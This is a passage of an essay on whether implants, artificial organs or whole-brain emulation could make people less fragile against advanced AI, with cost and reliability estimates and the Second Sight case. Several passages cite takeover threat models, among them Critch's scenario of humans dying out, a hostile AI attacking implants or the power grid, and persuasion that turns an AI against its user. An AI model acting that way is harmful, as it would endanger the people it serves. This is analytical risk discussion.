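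According to the CDC's fact sheet, radiation causes the bone marrow to fail first, at doses from 0.7 Gy, then the gut at around 10 Gy, and the brain and circulation at around 50 Gy, with some symptoms from 20 Gy. Someone with artificial marrow, gut and blood vessels might therefore survive several times the dose that kills people now. The brain would then set the limit, somewhere near the dose at which an ordinary, unhardened AI chip begins to make memory errors. A chip designer can switch to radiation-hardened parts, whereas a cyborg could add shielding but couldn't replace its brain with a hardened one.

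Spares are the usual remedy for a weak part. If one pump is enough, installing two that each have a 97 percent chance of lasting the year gives a 99.9 percent chance that at least one will last. People already have two kidneys and two lungs, but there is no way to give someone a spare living brain.

Toughening only some parts of the body helps even less against a deliberate attacker. The product rule describes accidents that strike parts at random, whereas an attacker looks for the part that is easiest to destroy. An invulnerable heart and lungs would not protect someone from a nerve poison or a virus that infects the brain.

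Implants also add parts that can fail. A machine heart needs a pump, a controller, a battery and a cable. If each has a 99.8 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is 99.2 percent, barely better than the 99 percent assumed for the living heart. Erler and Müller list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage as risks of brain implants, and add that a malicious third party might hijack the device. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain tissue, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to work with the remaining electrodes. A hostile AI could find an implant with a wireless connection easier to attack than a brain without an implant.

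The device also depends on the company that makes it, which is the easiest part to forget. If the manufacturer has a 5 percent chance each year of ending its support, and losing support counts as a failure, the 99.2 percent falls to 94.2 percent. Some people with implants have already lost support, including several hundred with eye implants.

Second Sight, a company in California, made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people blinded by an inherited disease. A camera on the wearer's glasses sent video to a small computer worn on the body, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina so that the wearer saw patterns of light. The implant sold for around $150,000. About 350 people received one of the company's retinal devices. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant. In 2020 it laid off most of its staff and nearly went out of business.

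Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, traced what happened to patients with Second Sight's implants. Those whose external equipment broke had to look for used parts, often with other patients' help. One man needed a brain scan but could not get the company's advice on whether it was safe with the device in his head. A woman's implant had switched off years earlier while she was changing trains in the New York subway. Second Sight tried to repair it but failed, and she kept it in her eye because removing it would have required more surgery.

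These people lost their sight a second time because a business failed, not because their bodies rejected the implants. Losing artificial vision is also less dangerous than losing an implant that keeps a person alive, such as a heart pump. In 2021, the large medical company Medtronic stopped selling one of its heart pumps after finding higher rates of stroke and death than with other pumps. About 4,000 people were still living with one. Medtronic promised to keep supporting them and had the money to do so.

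Public ownership, open designs and common standards for parts could make the supply chain safer. But it becomes more fragile as people lose economic influence. In Critch's story, the industries that decline are those that serve only humans, which include factories that make replacement hearts. A person with a living heart could survive for decades after such a factory closed.

### How much each method removes

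The methods differ in which hazards they touch and in how soon they could help people who are already adults.

| Method | What it could remove | What it leaves | When adults would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | one known pathogen at a time | new pathogens, every other hazard | within months |
| Gene therapy in adults | some risks in blood, liver and other reachable tissues | brain, air, food, heat | over years, tissue by tissue |
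| Embryo selection | part of the inherited risk of disease | nearly everything in the first table | about 20 years after it starts |
| Embryo editing | perhaps some infections and some radiation damage | brain, air, food, heat | about 20 years after it starts |
| Artificial organs | death from the failure of one organ | brain, and new needs for power and parts | now, for the very ill |
| Brain-computer interfaces | disability from paralysis or lost speech | every physical need | now, for a few dozen people |

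None of these ways of toughening the body removes the need for oxygen, food and a narrow range of temperatures, which is why keeping people alive is an ongoing expense. Vaccines, the most conventional of these measures, do the most to protect against blackmail.

The strongest argument for the cyborg depends on a distant technology, a sealed case in which machinery would feed the brain, cool it and keep it sterile. Its owner could cross poisoned land or work on an airless moon, and would no longer need a livable planet. But the case would be a smaller version of Clynes and Kline's bubble, and an unaltered person in a sealed building gets much the same protection. Engineers already know how to build that. The life support on the International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the crew's water. A brain uses only about a fifth of a resting body's energy, so a brain in a case would need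 less energy, as well as less room, than a whole body in a building. That would matter only if space and energy for people became very scarce.

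## Whole-brain emulation: how it would work, how far it has come and what it would cost

Whole-brain emulation would replace even the cyborg's living brain with a model running on computers. If that worked, the person would need electricity and cooling instead of air and food.

A simulation of a brain produces the right outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, drew this distinction in a 2008 roadmap for the field, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopted it. The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that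 it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain, so emulation has to start from the brain itself.

### From a dead brain to a running model

Every known way of mapping a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. Scanners that work on living people are much too coarse. Functional MRI, for example, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. The first step is therefore to fix the dead brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.

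Neurons pass signals at synapses, which are so small that an image needs a point about every 10 nanometers to show them properly. Electron microscopes can do this, but technicians must first slice the tissue into sections tens of nanometers thick. In expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in diapers, which swells in water and enlarges everything about 20 times in each direction. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometers, but after a 20-fold expansion, a 10-nanometer detail is 200 nanometers wide. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a 1.2-liter human brain would become nearly 10 cubic meters of gel, handled in small blocks. Expansion also makes the tissue's chemistry easier to see, because dyes can pick out particular proteins in expanded tissue, whereas different receptor proteins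 look alike in the gray images from electron microscopes.

Imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometers would divide it into about 1.2 × 10^21 cubes. At two bytes per cube, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, enough to fill 2.4 billion one-terabyte drives. The useful content is much smaller. If each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses takes 100 bits to describe, the total is about 2 petabytes, or 2,000 such drives.

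Software then traces each neuron from image to image to produce a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors. In the largest sample of human cortex yet mapped, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours. Max Schons reports in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that Google's tracing system PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would still leave nearly 4 billion hours, or about two million years of full-time work. Tracing therefore has to become almost fully automatic, which Schons expects to happen within a few years.

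Next, modelers assign equations to each neuron. One of the simplest models is called leaky integrate-and-fire:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* *I*

*V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ its resting voltage and *I* the current arriving from other neurons. *R* is the neuron's electrical resistance, and *τ* sets how quickly the voltage leaks back toward rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse to every neuron it connects to, and *V* resets. More detailed models track several kinds of electrical current separately and divide each neuron into compartments, because its branches do some computing of their own. Every model needs values for quantities like *τ* and the strength of each synapse, which researchers must either measure in living cells or infer from a cell's shape and proteins.

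The model also needs rules for how synapses change with experience, and it needs a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how closely this body must match the original. One view is that it should be a close copy, because a person's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of her limbs, and her hormones affect her moods. The other is that a rough substitute would do, because people remain themselves after losing limbs or having organs replaced. The second view assumes that the emulated brain can adapt to its new body, which requires synapses that can change.

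### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and 40 years later nobody has a faithful emulation of it.

An experiment by Randi and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, helps explain why. Randi's team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording how the others responded, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and a map of synapses does not show where they go or what they do.

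Even where signals follow the wiring, the same connections can produce different behavior depending on how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how quickly the receiving neuron recovers. Researchers can infer some of this from anatomy. In one part of the mouse cortex, for instance, larger synapses are reliably stronger. For the rest, they need recordings of living neurons, ideally from the same animal whose brain they later map.

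Those recordings are the hardest part to get for humans. The best recordings of worms cover about half of their neurons. In people, surgeons have used one type of probe to record up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron will never be possible. A human emulation would therefore have to predict what a neuron does from its appearance, using general rules learned from animals.

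Learning causes a separate problem because synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain forms and removes connections over days. In one well-studied pattern, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Neuroscientists think the brain stores memories through changes of this kind.

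Many brain models keep every synapse at a fixed strength. An otherwise perfect emulation built this way might recall its childhood and answer a question, but it would retain no trace of the conversation once its current activity died down. It also could not pick up new habits and skills, which even people with profound amnesia can usually do. Such an emulation would be of little help with Christiano's worry about losing the only full record of what a person values, because it could not remember yesterday's reasoning and so could not reconsider its values over the years.

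Biologists know much less about how synapses change than about how neurons fire. Scanning a brain in enough detail to resolve its synapses destroys the tissue, so no one can scan a whole brain, let it learn something and scan it again. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study, but may behave differently under artificial stimulation than they would in an animal. The rules that govern how synapses change also depend on brain chemistry. Benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, impair the formation of memories, and many antidepressants alter emotional responses. Slightly wrong rules might affect an emulation like a drug it could never stop taking, so that it started out recognizable and then drifted.

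*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study that combined a wiring map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data. The study gives the most complete account so far of how a vertebrate brain circuit learns, though it covers only one small circuit.

### What researchers have built so far

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
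| Roundworm | 300 | complete, for about ten individuals | crawl toward an attractive chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | reproduce a few reflexes and some brain activity |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000, with nerve cord | complete for both sexes | reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain, partly proofread | imitate patches of cortex |
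| Human | 86 billion | less than a millionth of the brain | run at full scale with guessed wiring |

The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, dates from 2024. It has 136 neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it crawls in the zigzag pattern of a real worm. Its makers adjusted the properties of its synapses by computer, rather than measuring them, until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm.

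Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the worms' biology. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. To reach about two minutes, the group would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Fruit fly models start from much better wiring. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled each of about 140,000 neurons in a fly connectome with the simple leaky integrate-and-fire equation. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. This was good evidence that wiring alone accounts for some behavior. But according to Schons, most of the virtual brain was silent, and the fly only fed and groomed.

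In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. In the company's video, a fly walks toward food, stops to brush dust off its antennae, and then eats. The Decoder covered the announcement under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more modestly, as a combination of brain and body models that had mostly been published already.

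The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates how the activity spreads. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Some set walking speed, some set direction, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, turns commands such as "walk forward" into movements of the six legs. Eon chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The fly had simulated vision, but Eon calls it somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected the fly's behavior. The model did not include hunger, hormones or learning.

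The demonstration showed that a brain model based on a connectome can exchange signals with a virtual body and produce recognizable behavior. It didn't show that the modeled brain can control walking, because the trained software produced the leg movements. Eon says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher and longtime advocate of preserving brains for later emulation, called the video misleading and said that truly uploading a fly is probably years to decades away. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the Berkeley model, is on Eon's team and owns shares in the company. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which he co-authored, discloses this.

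The most important fly result of 2026 came in September, when *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented the full wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, which made it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes it as the first to join a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck. Researchers can now trace a path from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs, and future models could use that path in place of some of the software Eon relied on. But the map doesn't directly show how each neuron responds or how synapses change. Making it took a decade-long partnership, and proofreading and labeling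 a fly brain still takes years of human work.

HHMI Janelia, the American research campus that led the male map project, reports that neurons differing between the sexes are a small fraction of the total but have effects throughout the nervous system. Small mistakes in tracing a brain's wiring might therefore also have large effects.

Another team published its map of a female fly in *Nature* in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the team found that the neurons controlling a body part mostly take their strongest input from sensors in the same part, while the brain's higher centers have only a weak influence. An emulation of a fly's brain without its nerve cord would therefore leave out much of what controls the fly's behavior, though nobody knows how far this holds for humans.

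Data from vertebrates are becoming richer too. Januszewski and Jain report that their group has released a preliminary dataset combining neural activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Researchers need such paired data to learn how structure predicts function.

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion, almost all of it for proofreading. Schons now thinks that new methods could do it in about five years for around $100 million.

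The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter. Of its roughly 16,000 neurons, experts had proofread 104 when the data came out. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, using about 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the connections from MRI scans of one team member's brain. But the scan divided the brain into cubes 3 millimeters wide, each containing about 2 million neurons on average. It could not show how individual neurons connect, so the simulation lost any memories stored in those connections. The simulation also ran between 65 and 120 times slower than a real brain.

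### The price of making one

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the model has to include. Computers have since become far faster and brain maps far larger, but nobody has settled how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding out with emulations of worms, fish and flies, adding and removing details to see which matter. Until this is settled, every cost estimate depends on a guess about how much detail is needed.

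Scanning is the easiest part to price. With electron microscopes at their current speeds, scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 machines. Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. The best current version images a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours, so one microscope would need about 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Other light microscopes work 56 times as fast, but their resolution is too low. No microscope yet combines that speed with the necessary resolution, but about 16,000 that did could scan a brain in a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost $4 billion. Extrapolating from today's methods, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that.

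Working out how neurons learn would add to the cost. Growing neurons, stimulating them and examining the results might cost $100 million for a million measurements, or $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million, and nobody knows how many are needed. Much of this work would have to be paid for only once, because people differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which their synapses change.

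Each person's brain has to be scanned separately. Even if the price fell to $1 billion a brain, the world's annual economic output of a little over $100 trillion would pay for only about 100,000 people. Emulation could protect a large part of humanity only if the price fell to a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

### The price of running one

Schons estimates that a human-scale simulation using the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 graphics chips. A rough calculation for more detailed neurons that can also learn gives a similar number.

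A simple program that updated every neuron and synapse in a human brain 10,000 times per second would need about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, 98 percent of them for synapses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 such operations per second, so the program would need about 200,000 chips even if moving data among them took no time. But an average neuron fires only about once a second, so nearly all of the synapse updates accomplish nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which might reduce the total work about 25-fold. Memory would then be the limit, because the computer has to keep the current state of every synapse ready for use.

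Let *S* be the number of synapses, *b* the bytes of memory per synapse and *M* the memory of one chip. The number of chips is

*N* = *S* × *b* / *M*

If an emulation needs *N* chips at *p* dollars an hour each and runs at *v* times human speed, each hour of the emulated person's experience costs *N* × *p* / *v* dollars. Storing 170 trillion synapses at 10 bytes each takes about 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost $40,000 an hour. Hiring the living person might cost $200 an hour if she is a senior professional, so the emulation would be 200 times as expensive.

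Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost of each hour of experience, but the practical maximum is around five times human speed. The chips have 100 microseconds to finish each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed and 10 at ten times. With 4.3 million neurons on each chip, the neuron equations alone take about 11 microseconds, which rules out ten times human speed, and the chips also need time to exchange signals. At five times human speed, an hour of experience would cost $8,000, or 40 times the living person's hourly pay.

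The following table changes one assumption at a time, at human speed.

| Assumption | H100 chips | Cost per hour | Compared with $200 labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes per synapse | 200,000 | $400,000 | 2,000 times |
| 20 bytes per synapse | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 times |
| 10 bytes per synapse | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 times |
| 5 bytes per synapse | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 times |
| Compressed to 10^15 operations per second | 15 | $30 | about one seventh |

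The figure of 10 bytes per synapse is optimistic. A synapse that can learn probably needs about 20, so 10 is realistic only if engineers can delete the weakest half of the connections. Nobody has tested how that would affect a detailed brain model or a person. If long-term learning depends on the state of many proteins at each synapse, even 20 bytes will be too few.

The assumed speed is optimistic too. At the Fudan simulation's slowest speed, an emulation using 20,000 chips would take 120 hours and cost $4.8 million to simulate one hour of brain activity.

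Cheaper chips would help, but memory improves more slowly than computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare leading supercomputers from 2004 and 2024. The newer machine was about 42,000 times as fast but had only 540 times as much memory. If the price of memory fell as quickly as supercomputer memory grew over that period, the emulation would take about 17 years to become as cheap as the living person. Special hardware might shorten that time. Intel's Hala Point, which imitates networks of neurons, has 128 billion artificial synapses, but it would take about 1,300 of these systems to match the number in a human brain.

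The bottom row of the table could overturn the whole estimate. It involves distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce the behavior of a larger model. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10^15 operations per second could match what the brain accomplishes. If an emulation could be distilled to that level, it would run on about 15 chips and cost less than the person did.

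But 15 chips hold only 1.2 terabytes of memory, about one bit for every 18 synapses, so the compressed version would have to discard nearly all the detail in the scan. It might still talk like the person for a few minutes. To learn how she would change over ten years, its trainers might have to run the full emulation through years of life, perhaps many times, which would be expensive and arguably cruel. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the compressed version would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would copy what she does and not the causes in her brain. It would resemble the diary model, though it would be based on a far better record of her.

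Without distillation, one emulated person would need about 20,000 chips, which could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a large AI model at 8 to 16 chips per copy. By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulated people.

### When it could arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic, and says that the costs could easily be ten times as high and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would probably be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains, so it would not make any particular person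 less fragile.

Faster AI progress is the obvious reason to expect emulation sooner. AI already traces neurons, and it could design experiments and write better simulation software. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, since many of these steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

Even with AGI, several stages would take months. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and working out the rules of learning would take at least two batches, one to find the rules and one to check them, so this stage would last 3 to 12 months. Scanning mice, running their emulations and comparing them with living mice might take another 2 to 4 months, and preparing and scanning the first human brain 2 to 4 more. The total is 7 to 20 months if nothing serious goes wrong. Scanning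 a human brain in three months would also require about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody has built yet.

About a year after AGI is therefore closer to the earliest possible date for whole-brain emulation than to a likely one. Some failures take time to appear. If an emulated person running at five times human speed began to lose her memory after ten years of experience, her makers would need two years to discover it. AI could reduce the number of failed attempts, but it couldn't make a slow failure appear sooner. The two estimates differ mainly in how many rounds of trial and error remain, and since nobody has yet emulated a worm, there is little evidence to settle which is right.

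In Critch's forecast, the last people die in the 2040s, so an emulation that arrived at the end of that decade would be too late. AGI could build one in time, but people would have to keep control of enough laboratories and chips for the work while still living in the bodies that put them at a disadvantage.

### Whether unfinished emulations would help AI first

Research on emulation could also make matters worse for humans by strengthening machines before it helps people keep up with them. Long before anyone can copy a whole person, researchers will understand some of how the brain works, such as how it learns from few examples or runs on so little energy. AI developers could use those discoveries immediately, without having to preserve anyone's memories or personality. Some researchers welcome this use. Carlos Ribeiro, a neuroscientist in Lisbon whose team contributed to the male fly map,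 says in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that fly brains could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems.

How much emulation research would speed up AI depends on how much AI still has to learn from brains. The idea of artificial neural networks came from biology, but most of the advances behind current AI came from engineering and mathematics. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and a $100 million emulation program makes up 7 percent of a year's relevant neuroscience. The program would then speed up AI by about 0.2 percent, or less than a day per year. These percentages are guesses, and a single major discovery about the brain could speed up AI far more than this estimate. But AI has been advancing quickly without such a discovery, and the more it can already do, the less a partial emulation could add.

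Another worry is that engineers will fill the gaps in a human emulation with machine learning, making the result less human than it looks. The fly and worm models give some grounds for this. Eon's fly walked convincingly because software had learned to imitate walking, and BAAIWorm's synapses were tuned to make its activity look right. In both cases, engineers filled in what nobody had measured by fitting the model to resemble the real animal. In a human emulation, the unmeasured parts might include how the person forms attachments or recovers from grief. A model trained on average people, or on what people write, could supply plausible behaviour that differs from the person's own.

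One reply is that filling gaps in this way need not make a model less faithful. If larger synapses are reliably stronger, a program that predicts strength from size is estimating a fact about that person's brain, much as a doctor estimates the strength of a bone from an X-ray. Researchers can test such predictions in animals by activating the same neuron in the model and in the living brain and comparing the results. Filling a gap with a rule that passes many such tests is much less worrying than filling it by imitating outward behavior.

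This reply works well for flies and fish, where researchers can carry out the tests. It is weaker for people, because no one can record a human brain in enough detail to make the comparison. The makers of a human emulation would have to rely on rules learned mostly from animals and judge the result largely by how it behaved. The person's family could question the emulation for weeks and find nothing wrong, but a good enough imitation would pass the same test.

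## What a person running on a computer would still depend on

An uploaded person, the result of a whole-brain emulation, could not suffocate, starve or catch smallpox. She would also escape the cyborg's main limit, a living brain for which nobody can make a spare. But she would need electricity and cooling whenever she was running, new chips as the old ones wore out, and network links to deal with people elsewhere. She would also need the owner of the machines to leave them switched on.

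The biggest improvement is that a supply failure need not be fatal. A living person breathing air with 8 percent oxygen dies within eight minutes. An emulation that loses power stops, but if a recent copy of its state survives in storage, it can start again a month later, and to the uploaded person no time will seem to have passed. She loses a month of influence, which could matter a great deal in a contest.

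Short stops would be routine. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty parts and other problems unexpectedly interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would stop about every two and a half hours. It would then restart from its last saved state, and the person would lose whatever she had experienced since then. Frequent saving and spare chips would make this tolerable.

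### Power and chips

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* left open whether the complicated infrastructure behind values held in machines is a bigger or smaller liability than the ecosystems behind living people. For an emulation on present hardware, the power supply alone is a large liability. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. An emulation running on 20,000 of them would need roughly 28 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling, or about as much as 23,000 American homes. An astronaut's food supplies 147 watts, so at that rate the emulation would use as much energy as is in the food of 190,000 people. Solar panels capture sunlight some 20 times as efficiently as crops, so powering the emulation with them would take as much sunlit land as growing food for about 9,500 people.

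Better chips will reduce these figures, but until they fall several thousandfold, moving people onto computers would increase the land and energy each person uses. Duvenaud's claim that an acre might one day support millions of virtual beings assumes far better hardware or much smaller minds.

Data center cooling can fail in the same heat that kills people. When London reached 40 °C in July 2022, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment there.

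The chips come from a very concentrated industry. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, largely in Taiwan, which imports more than 95 percent of its energy. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A new factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build. The security researcher Dan Geer, writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that dependence is transitive, and therefore so is risk. An uploaded person would depend on ASML and the suppliers of its mirrors and lasers, even without having heard of them. Manheim argues more generally in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that certain kinds of complexity make a civilization fragile enough to threaten its survival.

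Ecosystems can regrow after damage such as a forest fire, but a burned chip factory needs people or robots with the right tools to rebuild it. However, people can stockpile chips, which they can't do with an atmosphere. If every advanced factory closed tomorrow, existing chips would go on working for years, and a warehouse of spares could keep an emulation running for longer.

An uploaded person would need chips and power, but in a contest with machines it matters even more that the machines need them too. A plague kills people without damaging computers, whereas the destruction of TSMC's factories would hurt both sides. Uploading would therefore make the threat less one-sided, even if it made nobody safer.

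Uploaded people would still be more exposed to a power cut than a rival AI would. A large AI model can run on 8 to 16 chips, which fit in a cabinet or two and draw perhaps 10 to 25 kilowatts, while each uploaded person would need 28 megawatts. An AI that attacked the power grid could keep itself running on a diesel generator after the uploaded people had stopped running.

### Backups and shared causes of failure

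Storing an uploaded person would take far less equipment than running her. At 10 bytes per synapse, her state would take up 1.7 petabytes. That would fit on about 95 of the 18-terabyte magnetic tapes companies use for archives, so she could keep copies on several continents.

Suppose she has *n* copies, each with a probability *p* of failing in any given year, and someone replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all the copies fail in the same year is *p*^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent and three copies, this is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. But some events could destroy every copy at once. If such an event has a probability *c* each year, the chance of losing everything is

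*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

However many copies there are, *P* can't fall below *c*. The table uses an invented figure of 1 percent for *c*.

| Copies | Chance that all fail independently in one year | Chance of lasting a century, independent failures only | Chance of lasting a century, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 99% | 36% |
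| 5 | 0.00003% | over 99.99% | 37% |

Keeping three copies of an uploaded person instead of one greatly reduces the risk of losing that person. After that, almost all the remaining risk comes from a shared cause that would destroy every copy at once, so a thousand copies would be hardly safer than five.

Shared causes of failure are common in computing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A few months earlier, Google Cloud had made a mistake in the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, that deleted its systems in both of the locations where it had paid for duplicates. The fund recovered because it also kept backups with a different company. In September 2025 a fire at a government data center in South Korea destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, about half the size of the emulation described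 here. The files had no outside backup because the system was so large.

A power failure is less dangerous than any of these. It would stop every running copy on the same grid, but copies stored on tape would survive because tape keeps its contents without electricity.

### Whoever has access

Backups protect an emulated person against accidents but are much less help against somebody who wants to use that person. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) starts from Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase an emulation or change its mental states. An intruder could also copy the emulation without leaving a trace, and the emulation's survival would depend on hardware it might not control.

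Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An uploaded person whose computers have a single owner meets all three conditions in an extreme form, since she needs those computers to continue existing. Small children depend on their parents to a similar degree, but only until they grow up.

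Chomanski uses a thought experiment to decide whether such dependence makes it wrong to create emulations. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child for Balthasar, but the child will carry an indestructible implant that lets him alter its personality or kill it. Balthasar does nothing wrong by accepting if everyone in his world can be relied on to act justly, but accepting is plainly wrong if people there enjoy cruelty. Chomanski concludes that the problem lies mainly in what others will do with their power and what institutions restrain them. He prefers many competing providers to a single central one because an uploaded person becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent providers grows.

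This is good advice against a negligent or greedy owner, for the same reason that UniSuper was wise to use a second company. But every additional provider gives thieves another place to steal a copy. If each complete copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one over a century is 63 percent with one copy and 99 percent with five. Another copy can replace one that is destroyed, but a stolen copy may never be recovered, and its owner may never learn of the theft.

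Cryptography can get around this for stored copies. Engineers can encrypt the data and split it into five pieces so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. If each piece has a 5 percent chance of loss and a 1 percent chance of theft per year, the annual chance of losing the person is about one in 860, and the annual chance that a thief can rebuild her is about one in 100,000. Both figures again hold only if the failures are independent.

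A running emulation is harder to protect because ordinary computers must decrypt data to work on it. Some chips can hide data from the computer's owner, but the user must then trust the chip's maker.

Size gives some protection too. Copying a 1.7-petabyte emulation over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 38 hours, long enough for an alert operator to notice, and a thief would then need some 20,000 chips to run the copy. Compression would make uploading affordable, but it would also make uploaded people much easier to kidnap, because a 1.2-terabyte emulation would take about a minute and a half to copy and need only 15 chips to run.

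Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the safety of brain emulation depends largely on whether attackers or defenders win in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners of computing time can keep others from stealing it, and more likely to destabilize relations between states if theft is easy. They tentatively favored open development because they thought computers could be made secure enough, but warned that openness could be more dangerous if that proved wrong. They wrote before AI systems could find and exploit software flaws on their own. That ability helps defenders as well as attackers, but a person made of software has more to lose from a flaw that defenders miss.

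An owner can also harm an emulation without deleting or stealing her, by slowing her down. At a hundredth of human speed, she would still be reading about an election campaign when it ended. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists a right to run in real time among the protections Sandberg has discussed.

### Changing what a person wants

Persuasion is fifth on Christiano's list of eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. If an AI's goal is "do what this human wants", a rival can exploit it by changing what she wants, even if she is perfectly safe from plague. The AI, still following its goal, will then use all its resources for the rival's purposes. Her allies may not notice the change, whereas killing her would alert them.

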